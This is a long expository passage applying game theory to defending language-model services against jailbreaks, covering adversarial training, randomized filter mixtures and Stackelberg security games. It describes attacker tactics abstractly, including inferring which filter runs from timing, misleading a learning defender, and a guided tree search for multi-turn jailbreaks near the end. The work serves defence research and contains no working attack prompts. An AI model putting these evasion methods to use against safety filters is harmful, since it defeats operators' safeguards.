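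Researchers had already refuted Karlin's conjecture for players who break ties in an awkward way. Wang (2025), in *Tie-breaking Agnostic Lower Bound for Fictitious Play*, then found a counterexample with no ties after the first round, in which each player has ten choices and the gap shrinks as t^(−1/3). Abernethy, Lazarsfeld and Wibisono (2026), in *Arbitrarily Slow Polynomial Convergence of Fictitious Play*, proved that no rate of this kind holds for every game. For every whole number k ≥ 2, they constructed a game with (k + 1)² − 5 choices per player in which the gap shrinks as t^(−1/k). In the game with 31 choices each (k = 5), the players need 100,000 times as many rounds to make the gap ten times smaller. These games are deliberately difficult, and the gap may shrink much faster with real filters and attacks. Even so, a developer who patches every few days would complete only about a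 hundred rounds in a year, so Robinson's limit may matter little in practice.

If a game has several equilibrium strategies, the averages may not settle on one of them. Suppose the defender gets a third filter, C, which both attacks pass with probability 0.3. The defender should then always use C. Any mixture with between 20% and about 71% of attack 1 is equally good for the attacker, because none of these mixtures gives the defender a reason to switch from C. *Zero-Sum Fictitious Play Cannot Converge to a Point* (Moon, 2026) proves that the attacker's average in such a game cannot converge to any one mixture if the attacker starts without prior beliefs. This drift does not hurt the defender, since C limits the success rate to 0.3 regardless, but an analyst who watched the attacker's methods change from year to year could mistake it for a new strategy.

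Robinson's result also depends on the game being zero-sum. Moon lists some other classes of game in which fictitious play converges, but in 1963 Lloyd Shapley gave an example where it doesn't. When attacks differ in the effort they take, the contest may no longer be equivalent to a zero-sum game, and convergence isn't guaranteed.

Researchers still use fictitious play as a solver inside larger methods. In *Efficient Nash Equilibrium Computation for Cybersecurity Games*, Lanier, Farmer and Vorobeychik (2026) start with a payoff table covering a few strategies for each side, solve that small game, and train a new best response to each side's current mixture. They add the new strategies to the table and repeat. Solving the table takes milliseconds, but filling in one entry requires running a simulated network many times. One of their simulations is a network of language-model agents exposed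 to prompt injection. The payoffs for a real service would probably also be much harder for a developer to measure than the table would be to solve.

### Adversarial training that does not settle

In the two-filter example, best responses cycle because no pure equilibrium exists, but they can also cycle when a good pure equilibrium exists. *Nash Equilibria and Pitfalls of Adversarial Training in Adversarial Robustness Games* (Balcan, Pukdee and colleagues, 2022) proves this for a simple version of adversarial training, in which a developer repeatedly generates attacks on a classifier and retrains it on them.

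The classifier sorts inputs into two classes, labelled y = 1 and y = −1. It multiplies each feature of the input by a weight, adds up the results, and predicts the class from the sign of the total. The average value of feature i is μᵢ in one class and −μᵢ in the other, and the features are independent within each class. The attacker can shift every feature by up to ε. A feature is non-robust if |μᵢ| is no larger than ε, since the attacker can then cancel or reverse the difference in its average between the classes.

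Suppose a non-robust feature has an average of 0.01 in class 1, ε is 0.02, and the classifier gives the feature a positive weight. The attacker's best response is to shift the feature down by 0.02 in class 1 and up by 0.02 in the other class. The average in class 1 is now −0.01, so the retrained classifier gives the feature a negative weight. The attacker then reverses the shift, which makes the average 0.03, and the next classifier returns to a positive weight. Balcan and colleagues prove that the weight of a non-robust feature never keeps the same sign two rounds in a row, although it can become zero.

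The whole process fails to converge only if the classifier also keeps relying on non-robust features. Balcan and colleagues prove that this happens when the data contain one robust feature, which is right only some of the time, and many weak, non-robust ones, whose averages are all less than half of ε. The proof also requires bounded variances, enough weak features and a large enough penalty on large weights. Together the weak features predict the class very well on ordinary data, so the classifier relies on them again in each round of training.

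The same game has a pure Nash equilibrium, in which the classifier gives zero weight to every non-robust feature. Every equilibrium leads to this classifier. Balcan and colleagues construct an equilibrium attack that shifts each non-robust feature just far enough to make its average zero in both classes. A larger shift would make the feature informative again, with the opposite sign, and the defender would start using it.

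One study compared adversarial training with a method that takes the attacker's reply into account while choosing the weights. On artificial data with a reliable feature that was right 70% of the time, ordinary adversarial training reached 100% accuracy on clean inputs but 0% under attack, while the other method scored 70% on both. On images of handwritten zeros and ones, after ten rounds, accuracy under attack was about 20% for adversarial training and 80% for the other method. Adversarial training did about as well as the other method when the defender took only one small training step per round, but it got worse with more steps, so responding more completely to the latest attack weakened the defence.

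The proof concerns linear classifiers and players who find exact best responses, a setting far from that of large language models, and Balcan and colleagues acknowledge that practical training only approximates these conditions. Still, a filter may learn to recognise a style of wording that an attacker can easily change, and a developer who trains it only on the latest jailbreaks may get the same kind of reversal. Keeping old attacks in the training data should help. Alternating updates also do not always cycle. *CHASE* (2026) trained attacker and defender models against each other for three rounds and reports that the defender's average score for harmful answers fell from 0.272 to 0.162 to 0.115.

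Small changes to the attacker's payoff can remove the pure equilibrium. The attacker in Balcan and colleagues' game shifts every input, even when this cannot change the prediction. *Randomization matters* (Pinot, Ettedgui and colleagues, 2020) studies an attacker who incurs a small penalty for changing inputs and so leaves alone those too far from the boundary between the classes. With one kind of penalty, the attacker moves the inputs near the boundary across it. The defender then does better by changing the labels it assigns near the boundary, and the old attack is no longer the best one. Pinot and colleagues prove that this game has no pure equilibrium, so if each side keeps switching to its best response, they never settle on a fixed classifier and a fixed attack.

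### When an attacker will switch

In these models, the attacker has knowledge and motives that a real attacker may lack. To switch methods, an attacker must first notice the patch. If an attack used to work 70% of the time, three failures in a row are suspicious, because without a patch they would happen less than 3% of the time. If it used to work 5% of the time, it takes 59 straight failures before the probability of such a run without a patch falls below 5%. Refusal messages can make a patch easier to notice, but other changes are almost invisible. In Lanier and colleagues' simulation of language-model agents, the attacker cannot see when the defender resets an agent and has to probe the network to find out which agents it still controls.

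The attacker must also know another method or be able to find one. Someone who knows only attack 1 cannot raise their success rate above 0.1 once the defender moves to filter A, and the defender then has no reason to move again. British card criminals had alternatives because foreign cash machines still accepted cloned cards. A novice who copied a jailbreak from a website may have no alternative until someone publishes another.

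Finally, the new method must yield enough successes before the next patch to justify the effort of finding it. Suppose an attacker makes ten attempts a day and needs 20 extra successes to justify searching for attack 2. Against filter A, switching from attack 1 to attack 2 gains 0.7 × 10 = 7 successes a day. If the developer permanently patches attack 2 after nine days, the attacker gains 63 successes and the search is worthwhile. If the patch comes after two days, the attacker gains only 14, and one who expects this has no reason to search. An attacker who values each success ten times as highly needs only two extra successes and would search in either case, so faster patching deters the least motivated attackers first.

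## Why a random mix of defences can beat any fixed one

In the running example, the random mix that holds the attack success rate at 0.45 uses filter A for five requests in twelve.

### Solving the two-filter game

Let y be the probability that the defender runs filter A. Attack 1 then succeeds with probability

0.1y + 0.7(1 − y) = 0.7 − 0.6y,

and attack 2 with probability

0.8y + 0.2(1 − y) = 0.2 + 0.6y.

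The attacker will use whichever attack succeeds more often, so the defender should make the larger of these two numbers as small as possible. Raising y lowers one number and raises the other, so the larger is smallest when they are equal. Setting 0.7 − 0.6y = 0.2 + 0.6y gives y = 5/12, and both attacks then succeed with probability 0.45. The better fixed choice, filter B, lets attack 1 through with probability 0.7, so mixing lowers the attacker's success rate by 0.25.

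The attacker can do the same calculation. If the attacker uses attack 1 with probability x, the success rate is 0.8 − 0.7x against filter A and 0.2 + 0.5x against filter B. Both equal 0.45 at x = 1/2. The defender can hold the success rate to at most 0.45 and the attacker can keep it from falling below that, so 0.45 is the value of the game.

Both calculations use the indifference condition. In equilibrium, all the attacks that the attacker sometimes uses must do equally well against the defender's mixture, because otherwise the attacker would drop the worse ones. The same is true of the defender's filters. Each side's probabilities are therefore the ones that make the other side indifferent, which can give odd results. Suppose again that filter B's wrong refusals add 0.1 to the developer's loss. The developer still uses B just as often, because the two attacks still do equally well only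 at y = 5/12. Instead, the attacker's mixture changes. The probability of attack 1 falls from 1/2 to 5/12, which makes filter B just useful enough to justify its wrong refusals.

Despite its guarantee, the mixture can do worse than a single filter against an attacker who knows fewer attacks. Someone who knows only attack 1 would succeed at a rate of 0.1 against filter A alone, but 0.45 against the mixture.

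### Larger games

With more attacks and filters, some of them will usually have probability zero in equilibrium, and nobody knows in advance which. Linear programming, a method for optimising a linear expression under linear constraints, deals with this. The defender chooses the probabilities y(j) and a number v to

minimise v, subject to Σⱼ M(i, j) · y(j) ≤ v for every attack i, Σⱼ y(j) = 1 and every y(j) ≥ 0.

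Each inequality keeps the success rate of one attack at or below v. The attacker chooses probabilities x(i) to maximise a number w, with a success rate of at least w against every filter. These two problems are duals, so they have the same optimal value, which gives another proof of von Neumann's minimax theorem. Some optimal mixture contains no more filters than there are attacks in the table, so a developer who groups attacks into three classes never needs to mix more than three filters.

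The developer can only estimate the table's entries. If each entry is off by at most τ, the mixture that is optimal for the estimated table guarantees a result within 2τ of the true value. Lanier and colleagues prove a sharper bound, which weights each error by how often the opponent's equilibrium mixture uses the corresponding strategy. In one of their games, each side had 21 strategies but used only two in equilibrium, and measuring 80 of the 441 entries would have been enough. In another, each side used 12 strategies, and 360 entries would have been needed. Neither bound covers an attack that the developer has left out of the table.

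### How a patch changes the mix

Suppose the developer patches filter A so that attack 2 gets past it with probability 0.3 instead of 0.8. Attack 1 still succeeds with probability 0.7 − 0.6y, but attack 2 now succeeds with probability 0.2 + 0.1y. The two are equal at y = 5/7, and the value of the game falls to about 0.27. The attacker's condition becomes 0.3 − 0.2x = 0.2 + 0.5x, which gives x = 1/7. Attack 2 therefore rises from half of all attempts to 6/7, even though the patch weakened it.

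Against attack 1, filter A is better than filter B by 0.6, both before and after the patch. Against attack 2, the patch cut filter B's advantage from 0.6 to 0.1. To stop the defender from settling on filter A, the attacker now has to use attack 2 six times as often as attack 1. If the attacker kept to the old even split, the defender would always use filter A, and the attacker would succeed with probability 0.2.

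A patch lowers the attacker's success rate only if the developer also shifts requests towards the repaired filter. If the developer installs the patch but keeps running filter A with probability 5/12, attack 1 still succeeds 45% of the time and attack 2 only 24%, so the attacker switches entirely to attack 1 and the patch achieves nothing. Shifting requests towards the repaired filter makes attack 1 less useful, and the attacker returns to attack 2. A developer who then saw many more attempts with attack 2, the patched attack, could easily and mistakenly conclude that the patch had failed.

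The table shows what happens as the developer improves the patch.

| Attack 2's success against filter A | Defender's use of filter A | Attacker's use of attack 2 | Success rate with the best mix | Success rate with the best fixed filter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 42% | 50% | 0.45 | 0.70 |
| 0.5 | 56% | 67% | 0.37 | 0.50 |
| 0.3 | 71% | 86% | 0.27 | 0.30 |
| 0.2 | 83–100% | 100% | 0.20 | 0.20 |

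At 0.3, mixing beats the best fixed filter by only about 0.03, and at 0.2 it has no advantage. Randomising helps most when a developer's defences have serious but different weaknesses, and helps less as the developer repairs them.

### Mixtures of classifiers

Von Neumann's theorem covers games with finitely many options, such as the short list of filters in the example. It does not apply directly when a developer trains a classifier, because there are infinitely many possible classifiers and infinitely many ways to alter an input. Pinot and colleagues proved that when the attacker incurs a small penalty for each altered input, no pure equilibrium exists and a mixture can beat any fixed classifier. Let h₁ be a fixed classifier, and let h₂ be the defender's best response to the best attack on h₁. Let λ be the penalty for altering one input, on a scale where fooling the classifier is worth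 1. If the defender runs h₁ with probability α and h₂ otherwise, the attacker's best payoff is strictly lower than against h₁ alone, provided that α is less than 1 but greater than both λ and 1 − λ.

This condition suggests that the mixture gains by making attacks on h₁ less reliable without making attacks on h₂ worthwhile. If the penalty λ is 0.2 and α is 0.9, an attack that fools only h₂ succeeds with probability 0.1, which is less than the penalty, so the attacker doesn't attempt it. An attack that fools only h₁ is still worthwhile, but it now works 90% of the time instead of always. As the penalty approaches zero, α has to approach 1, and the mixture hardly differs from h₁.

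The benefit of randomising also depends on how difficult it is for the attacker to adapt. *Strategic Classification with Randomised Classifiers* (2025) studies people who alter their own data to get a favourable decision. Mixtures of two decision trees did better than the best single tree only when altering the data was moderately difficult. Presumably people alter their data anyway when it is easy, and leave it alone when it is very difficult. Mixing still helped when people pooled what they had observed, whereas hiding a fixed classifier no longer did.

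In *Mixed Nash Equilibria in the Adversarial Examples Game* (2021), Meunier, Scetbon and colleagues removed the penalty and let the attacker randomise as well. They proved that the minimax equality then holds, so the defender can get as close as it likes to the value of the game. An exact equilibrium exists if the list of classifiers is finite. The proof requires a bounded loss and a continuity condition that ordinary neural networks meet.

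Their motivating example has three inputs, the numbers −1, 0 and 1. Half of the data are zeros, which are in the negative class, and the rest are split evenly between −1 and 1, which are in the positive class. The attacker can move any input by up to 1. One classifier labels only inputs below −0.5 as positive, and the other only inputs above 0.5. Against either one alone, the attacker can make every prediction wrong. If the defender tosses a coin to choose between them, moving a zero to one side fools only one of the two, and the error rate falls to 3/4. The attacker should also toss a coin to choose which way to move each zero. If the zeros always moved right, the defender could cut the error rate to 1/2 by using only the first classifier.

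However, a classifier that labelled everything negative would be wrong on only half of the data, whatever the attacker did. More generally, Gnecco Heredia, Pydi and colleagues (2023) prove in *On the Role of Randomization in Adversarially Robust Classification* that, for any randomised classifier with two classes, some fixed classifier does at least as well.

The proof turns the randomised classifier into a family of fixed ones. Let h(x) be the probability that the randomised classifier labels x positive. For each threshold t between 0 and 1, one fixed classifier labels x positive when h(x) > t. The randomised classifier's error rate under attack is at least the average of the fixed classifiers' error rates, so at least one fixed classifier must be as good or better. In the three-number example, thresholds below 1/2 give a classifier that is always wrong under attack, and higher thresholds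 give the one that labels everything negative. Their error rates are 1 and 1/2, which average to 3/4, the same as the coin toss.

This reconciles two sets of results that seemed to conflict. A mixture can beat every classifier on a given list, but in a two-class task a developer can combine the classifiers on that list into a fixed one that matches the mixture. The fixed classifier is a weighted vote among the mixture's members, so the developer may have to run all of them on each input, whereas the mixture runs only one. A filter that either blocks or allows a request is a two-class classifier, so in this setting the main reason to randomise filters is to save computation.

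For tasks with more than two classes, however, Gnecco Heredia, Sammut and colleagues (2025) constructed data on which randomising significantly lowers the best achievable error rate. Their paper, *Unveiling the Role of Randomization in Multiclass Adversarial Classification*, also identifies three structural conditions that the data must meet for randomising to help at all.

### How much a mixture gains over its members

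The 2023 paper also gives an exact condition for a mixture to beat the best classifier in it. The condition depends on what Gnecco Heredia and colleagues call the matching penny gap, after a game in which one player wins if two coins match and the other wins if they differ. For each input, the gap is the share of the mixture that the attacker could fool with a separate change for each classifier, minus the largest share that any single change can fool. The mixture's error rate equals its members' average error rate minus the average gap across inputs, so mixing helps only if the average gap is larger than the difference between the members' average error rate and the best member's.

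We can do the same calculation for the two filters. Before the patch, an attacker who knew every draw would succeed with probability 5/12 × 0.8 + 7/12 × 0.7 ≈ 0.742. An attacker who doesn't know the draw succeeds with probability 0.45, so keeping the draw secret lowers the attacker's success probability by 0.292. But 0.742 is 0.042 higher than the probability when the defender always uses filter B, so the net gain from randomising is 0.25. After the patch, secrecy lowers the probability by 0.143, but the average with known draws is 0.114 higher than for the best fixed filter, so the net gain is about 0.03.

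For two classifiers the condition is simpler still. In Dbouk and Shanbhag (2023), *On the Robustness of Randomized Ensembles to Adversarial Perturbations*, η₁ and η₂ are the shares of inputs on which an attacker can fool each classifier. P is the share on which the attacker can fool either one but no single change fools both. If P is greater than the difference between η₁ and η₂, the best mixture is an even coin toss, with an error rate of

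½(η₁ + η₂ − P).

Otherwise the defender should always use the better classifier. With η₁ = 0.50, η₂ = 0.55 and P = 0.15, the coin toss lowers the error rate from 0.50 to 0.45. The filter example has a different optimum, 5/12, because its attacker chooses between two classes of prompt with known average success rates instead of choosing the best change for each input.

### Weak tests and better mixtures

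Pinot and colleagues tested a random mix of two networks on CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs in ten classes. They trained the first network against attacks in the usual way and the second on attacks against the first, then used the first with probability 0.8 and the second otherwise. Under attack, the mixture classified 55% of the pictures correctly, compared with 42% for the first network alone. On ordinary pictures, the mixture was 80% accurate and the first network 83%.

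The attack in this test looked for the change that most increased the average loss of the two networks. *Adversarial Vulnerability of Randomized Ensembles* (Dbouk and Shanbhag, 2022) showed that such an attack can miss changes that would work. Suppose an attacker can move an input by a distance of up to 1, and that fooling one classifier takes a move of 0.9 to the east and fooling the other takes 0.9 to the north. The averaged attack moves the input north-east, which covers only about 0.71 in each direction and fools neither classifier. An attacker who moved it east would fool the first classifier and so succeed half the time.

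Dbouk and Shanbhag wrote an attack that targets the classifiers one at a time and keeps a change only if it does not raise the mixture's accuracy. They rebuilt the mixtures with five kinds of network. With the smallest kind, the mixture's accuracy was 61.1% under the averaged attack but 40.7% under the new one, below the 45.7% of the first network alone. The mixture was also less accurate than the single network with the other four kinds, and on three more image datasets.

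A short calculation would have shown that the mixture's score of 61.1% was too high because the attack used to test it was weak. An attacker can fool the second network on every picture, because its training did nothing to protect it. The first network, which ran about 90% of the time, could be fooled on at least 54.3% of pictures. An attacker who targets the first network on those pictures and the second on the rest causes an error rate of at least 0.9 × 0.543 + 0.1 × 0.457, or about 53%. The mixture's accuracy under this attack could therefore be no higher than about 47%.

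Classifiers that seem to have different weaknesses can still be fooled by the same altered picture. Dbouk and Shanbhag mixed three networks that another group had trained to have different weaknesses. Each resisted about 87% of the attacks made for the others. The mixture's accuracy was 43% under the averaged attack and 15% under the new attack. If each altered picture had fooled only one of the three networks, accuracy should have stayed well above 50%, so most of the altered pictures must have fooled at least two.

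These results discredited the training procedure but not the theorem. Gnecco Heredia and colleagues, one of whom co-wrote the 2020 paper, accept that existing ways of training such mixtures are inadequate. Meunier and colleagues reported more modest gains. Their mixtures beat a single network by a little over one percentage point under attack, and training took about four times as long with two networks and twelve times as long with four.

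The most useful reply to Dbouk and Shanbhag's criticism is their own 2023 paper, in which they train each new network on attacks against the whole current mixture, including the new one, so that no member is left defenceless. Under their stronger attack, a mixture of five small networks reached 47.4% accuracy, compared with 42.0% for one. With a larger network, a mixture of four reached 52.13%, using a quarter of the computing of a method that ran all four together, combined their outputs and reached 52.15%.

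In theory, the gains could be much larger. If an attacker can fool each of four classifiers on half of the inputs, a mixture of them could have an error rate as low as 12.5%. Real mixtures have much higher error rates because a change that fools one classifier often fools others.

Finding the best mixture is also hard when the developer can adjust every parameter of every network. The algorithms of Meunier and colleagues have guarantees only for a finite list of classifiers. In *Towards Optimal Randomized Strategies in Adversarial Example Game*, Xie, Zhang and colleagues (2023) designed an algorithm for the general case. It adjusts the networks and gradually moves probability towards those that currently do best, while the attacker responds to the defender's average strategy so far, much as in fictitious play. They prove that an idealised, continuous-time version converges to a mixed equilibrium,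 but the proof does not cover the practical version, which takes discrete steps with a few networks.

### When mixing is useless

Mixing cannot help if one defence is at least as good as all the others against every attack. Filter A becomes such a defence in the last row of the patch table, and the guard model that Alotaibi and Ahmed tested comes close. A single defence can also be the best choice without being the best against every attack. In the fictitious-play example, both attacks pass the third filter with probability 0.3. That filter beats any mixture of A and B, although filter A is better against attack 1 and filter B is better against attack 2.

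A developer who can run every defence on every request also has little reason to choose between them. In the running example, suppose both filters check each request and the service blocks any request that either one flags. Attack 1 then succeeds with probability at most 0.1 and attack 2 with at most 0.2, compared with 0.45 for the mixture. But if each filter wrongly blocks 1% of harmless requests, the two together may block up to 2%, while the mixture blocks 1%. A developer who finds 2% too high can block only the requests that both filters flag, or combine the filters' scores in some other way.

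A fixed vote can replace even a mixture with too many members to run in full. *Distributional Adversarial Loss* (2024) describes a classifier that draws several members at random once, then takes a majority vote of those same members on every input. With high probability, its performance under attack is close to that of the original randomised classifier. The number of draws it needs grows only with the logarithm of the number of possible attacks. The same input always gets the same answer, so an attacker gains nothing by resending it.

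Finally, mixing does not protect against a weakness that all the defences share. Suppose a third attack gets past both filters with probability 0.6. No mixture of A and B can then bring the attacker's success rate below 0.6, so the gain over using filter B alone falls from 0.25 to 0.1. If the third attack succeeds with probability 0.7 or more, the gain is zero. Filters that a developer trains on the same examples probably share many gaps. If a jailbreak works against all of them, the developer would do better to patch it or add a different kind of defence than to adjust the probabilities.

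## When the attacker can study the defence first

The developer of a public service has to deploy a defence before anyone can attack it. An attacker can then open an account, send test prompts for weeks and read whatever the developer has published before choosing a method. Game theorists model this order of events as a Stackelberg game, in which the leader (here, the developer) commits to a strategy and the follower (the attacker) sees it and chooses a best response.

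### What the attacker may know

In the running example, the best mixture uses filter A on 5/12 of requests. It limits the attacker to a 45% success rate even after the developer publishes it. Only the random draws that choose the filter for each request need to stay secret, since an attacker who saw all of them would succeed about 74% of the time.

If an attacker can work out the draw on only a share q of requests, perhaps from small differences in response time, the attacker's success rate is about 0.45 + 0.29q. The mixture remains the developer's best choice until q reaches 6/7, or about 86%. Beyond that, the developer does better to run filter B on every request, which keeps the success rate at 0.7.

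Cryptographers make a similar division between public and secret information. In 1883 Auguste Kerckhoffs argued that a cipher should stay secure even if the enemy knows how it works, as long as the key is secret. Here the draw corresponds to the key, and the filters and their probabilities correspond to the rest of the cipher. Drawing again for every request is like changing the key each time, so a leaked draw soon loses its value. But the protection is much weaker than a cipher's, because a modern key has too many possible values to guess, while an attacker who guesses which of two filters is running will be right about half the time.

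### How commitment can help the defender

In a zero-sum game, the leader gains nothing by going first, because the minimax theorem gives the same value in either order. A leader can gain when the players' interests are only partly opposed. Suppose attack 2 does half as much harm as attack 1, although the attacker values both equally. If neither side can see the other's strategy, the developer's expected loss in the Nash equilibrium is 0.3, counting each success with attack 1 as a loss of 1. Now suppose the developer announces that it runs filter A on 42% of requests, slightly more than 5/12. Attack 2 becomes the attacker's best response by a small margin. It succeeds about 45% of the time, so the developer's expected loss falls to about 0.23.

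Vincent Conitzer and Tuomas Sandholm published a general method for finding the best commitment in 2006. For each attack, the defender uses a linear program to find its best mixture among those that make that attack a best response. It then adopts the best of these mixtures. In the example, attack 1 is a best response when filter A's share is at most 5/12, and the lowest loss in that range is 0.45. Attack 2 is a best response when the share is at least 5/12, and the lowest loss there is 0.225. The defender therefore chooses the second mixture, which sets filter A's share at exactly 5/12 and leaves the attacker indifferent between the two attacks. The standard solution is a strong Stackelberg equilibrium, in which an indifferent attacker is assumed to choose the attack that is better for the defender. The defender can usually avoid relying on this assumption by making a small adjustment, such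 as the move to 42%.

The defender also needs to know the attacker's payoffs. Some algorithms learn them by trying different commitments and watching the responses. Gan, Guo and colleagues (2019), in *Manipulating a Learning Defender and Ways to Counteract*, showed that an attacker can mislead these algorithms by responding as if it had different payoffs. The defender then usually learns its maximin strategy, the one with the best worst case. In the example, an attacker could pretend to want the most harmful outcome. The developer would then run filter A on two-thirds of requests, which limits its loss to 0.3 against either attack. Attack 2 would succeed 60% of the time instead of 45%.

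### Security games

Much of the theory concerns guards and patrols. *Stackelberg Security Games* (Sinha, Fang and colleagues, 2018) describes a basic security game in which a defender has too few resources to protect every target; in its example, two guards must protect four targets. The payoffs depend only on which target the attacker chooses and whether a resource covers it.

| Target | Attacker's payoff, unguarded / guarded | Defender's payoff, unguarded / guarded | Best probability of a guard |
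|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 / −1 | −1 / 0 | 0.50 |
| 2 | 2 / −4 | −2 / −1 | 0.33 |
| 3 | 4 / −4 | −3 / 0 | 0.50 |
| 4 | 10 / −5 | −10 / −2 | 0.67 |

With these probabilities, the attacker expects a payoff of zero from every target. The defender would prefer an attack on target 1, where its expected payoff is −0.5, and can cause one by guarding that target slightly less. If the defender guarded every target half the time, the attacker would choose target 4 and the defender's expected payoff would be −6. A developer has a similar problem when its staff can read only some of the conversations its filters flag, and choosing conversations with equal probability could be just as wasteful.

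Some attackers do not study the defence, perhaps because surveillance is expensive or the guards wear plain clothes. The defender may then not know whether to use the best commitment or a Nash strategy. In *Stackelberg vs. Nash in Security Games*, Korzhyk, Yin and colleagues (2011) proved that in many security games the best commitment is also a Nash strategy. This holds when any resource that can cover a group of targets can also cover any part of that group. Airport checkpoints meet this condition because each covers a single target, but air marshals do not because they have to fly complete tours.

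The proof first replaces the defender's payoffs with the negatives of the attacker's. This makes the game zero-sum but does not change the defender's equilibrium strategies, because rescaling the attacker's probability of attacking each target compensates for the change. The defender's Nash strategies are therefore the ones that minimise the attacker's best payoff. A commitment that leaves the attacker with more than this minimum cannot be the best one, because the defender could do better by increasing the protection of all the attacker's favourite targets while keeping them the favourites. The condition on groups guarantees that the defender can make this adjustment.

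Without the condition, the two strategies can differ greatly. In one of Korzhyk and colleagues' examples, a single guard can protect targets 1 and 2 only as a pair, and the defender much prefers an attack on target 1. The best commitment guards the pair half the time, since the attacker would no longer choose target 1 if the pair were guarded more often, and gives the defender a payoff of 9.5. In the Nash equilibrium, the guard always protects the pair, the attacker chooses target 2, and the defender gets −2. The two strategies also differ in many games where the attacker can hit several targets at once. An attacker who can send a language model many prompts may be closer to that case.

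### The evidence from airport police

In August 2007 the police at Los Angeles International Airport began to schedule vehicle checkpoints with ARMOR, a program that solves a Stackelberg game, and that November they began to use it for dog patrols in the terminals. *Using Game Theory for Los Angeles Airport Security* (Pita, Jain and colleagues, 2009) describes a game in which the police choose a probability for each combination of roads. Several types of attacker, such as terrorists, drug smugglers and petty criminals, learn these probabilities and choose a road. Because the police do not know which type they face, finding the best probabilities is NP-hard, which means that no known method solves every large case quickly. With n types and k attacks for each, an ordinary payoff table would need kⁿ columns. ARMOR's algorithm keeps a separate table for each type, which is much faster in practice.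 The schedule is optimal only if the payoffs are accurate.

*A Framework for Evaluating Deployed Security Systems* (Taylor, Kiekintveld and colleagues, 2010) collected the evidence on whether ARMOR worked. In the program's own model, three dog teams on its schedule protected the airport better than six on a uniformly random one. With equal numbers of teams, ARMOR was bound to win, because it had optimised for the same payoffs and the same perfectly rational attackers, so only the size of its advantage is informative. More independent evidence came from laboratory experiments in which volunteers earned money by trying to rob pirates who guarded their gold on different schedules. ARMOR's schedules beat uniform randomising in every condition, whether the volunteers could observe the pirates' strategy perfectly or not at all.

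Field data on ARMOR's effect are limited. In January 2009, seven stops at ARMOR checkpoints found firearms, but Taylor and colleagues had no earlier figure to compare this with. Before ARMOR, the police had run one checkpoint a day in a fixed, repeating order, which an observer could have learned. A larger budget later allowed several checkpoints at once, so a fall in crime would not have shown how much randomising contributed. Nobody can count the attacks that the checkpoints deterred. According to *AI for Social Impact* (2020), internal evaluations led the police to keep the system for another ten years, which suggests that they found it useful but is weak evidence of its effect on attackers.

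*Human-Agent Decision-making* (2016) reports the best field test, a controlled experiment on patrols against fare evasion. Game-theoretic patrol schedules did significantly better than random schedules that officers supplemented with real-time knowledge. Both sets of schedules were random, so the result supports using a game to choose the probabilities, but the experiment did not compare randomising with a fixed routine. Deployed systems are also hard for outsiders to check because the payoffs used in them remain largely inaccessible, as *GUARD* (2025) points out.

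*VCAO* (Mishra, 2026) uses a language model to search for software vulnerabilities. The model solves a Stackelberg game to divide a budget among parts of the Linux operating system. In a test on 847 known vulnerabilities, replacing the game with a simpler allocation rule reduced the severity-weighted yield by 21%. The test measured how efficiently the system searched, and no real attacker responded to the system.

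### When secrecy beats commitment

ARMOR received wide press coverage, and Taylor and colleagues argue that attackers gain no advantage from knowing about it. Yet police forces also hide some of their resources by using plain-clothes officers and unmarked cars. *Comparing Strategic Secrecy and Stackelberg Commitment in Security Games* (Guo, An and colleagues, 2017) shows when hiding resources is better than revealing them.

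In their example, a police station has one or two patrols each day, with equal probability, and three districts to protect. A successful attack is worth 12 in district A or B and 2 in district C, and the police lose what the attacker gains. With one patrol, the police cover A and B half the time each and lose 6 on average. With two patrols that the attacker can see, they cover A and B with probability 7/8 each and C with probability 1/4, and lose 1.5 on average.

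Now suppose the police always hide the second patrol. The attacker sees one patrol and cannot tell whether there is a second. On days with two patrols, the police cover A and B completely and leave C open. An attack on A or B is still worth 3 on average, because it earns 6 on the half of days with only one patrol, so the attacker prefers it to the 2 available in C. The police lose nothing on days with two patrols and 6 on the others, as before.

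Guo and colleagues prove that hiding resources is never worse than commitment in a zero-sum game. But commitment can do better if the police also gain 8 from catching an attacker in district C. By showing both patrols, they can then steer the attacker to C and earn 0.5, while secrecy earns them zero. Guo and colleagues also generated random games in which the defender's payoffs were a weighted average of the attacker's losses and unrelated random numbers. On average, secrecy did better when the weight on the attacker's losses was above about 0.93, and commitment did better when it was lower. If attacks on a language model differed in harm but not in their worth to the attacker, the game would be closer to the cases where commitment does better.

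The police in this example hide how many patrols they have, so the attacker does not know which game they are playing. In the two-filter example, the equivalent would be a third filter that the developer runs only on some days and never mentions. Hiding it could help, but the benefit depends on the attacker not finding out. If the attacker learns that two patrols are on duty and that C is open, the police lose 2, compared with 1.5 if they had shown both patrols. If they keep covering only A and B, hiding is better only while the chance of discovery is below 75%. Thousands of people can test a public service and share what they find, so they will probably discover a hidden filter sooner than an attacker would discover a plain-clothes patrol. A developer should therefore choose defences that would still be adequate after discovery, as Kerckhoffs advised for ciphers, and treat any added protection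 from secrecy as a bonus.

### A game tree for jailbreaks

A jailbreak can take several turns, with the attacker adjusting each prompt to the last reply. Zhengye Han and Quanyan Zhu model this as a game tree in *Toward a Dynamic Stackelberg Game-Theoretic Framework for Agentic AI Defense*. In each round the attacker sends a prompt, and the defender accepts, refuses or redirects it. A branch ends in a safe conversation, a block or a jailbreak. A jailbreak gives the attacker 1 and the defender −1, and every other ending gives both 0.

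In principle, one can solve such a game by working backwards from its possible endings. At each point, the defender chooses the reply that leads to its best result, assuming the attacker follows with its best prompt. The defender has to consider later turns because a redirection that looks safe may allow a jailbreak one turn later.

This model does not penalise refusals, so a defender who refused every prompt would be playing optimally, and the equilibrium cannot show how much a useful service should refuse. The attacker also sees every reply before responding, so the defender cannot hide the result of a random choice and gains nothing by randomising.

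Who leads in such a game is debatable. Zhu (2025), in *LLM-Stackelberg Games*, treats the user as the leader because the prompt comes before the reply. That is reasonable within a single exchange, but the developer settled how the model would respond before the conversation began. Zhu also notes that followers usually see only the action taken, not the probabilities behind it, so an attacker would have to estimate the developer's mixed strategy from many replies.

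Nobody can write out the whole tree, so Han and Zhu explore it with the rapidly-exploring random tree, a method from robot motion planning. The search repeatedly generates a random candidate, finds the closest prompt already in the tree and tries a new prompt between the two. It continues from prompts that get a safe or redirecting reply and abandons those that the model refuses. A stronger, guided version runs trial continuations and concentrates on the branches with the most jailbreaks.

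Their defender, the "Purple Agent", runs similar searches. It stores prompts that caused a jailbreak, along with simulated follow-ups that would have caused one. It then blocks any new prompt that is very close in meaning to a stored one, with a similarity of about 0.94 or more out of a maximum of 1. The table shows the average number of jailbreaks that the guided search found over five runs.

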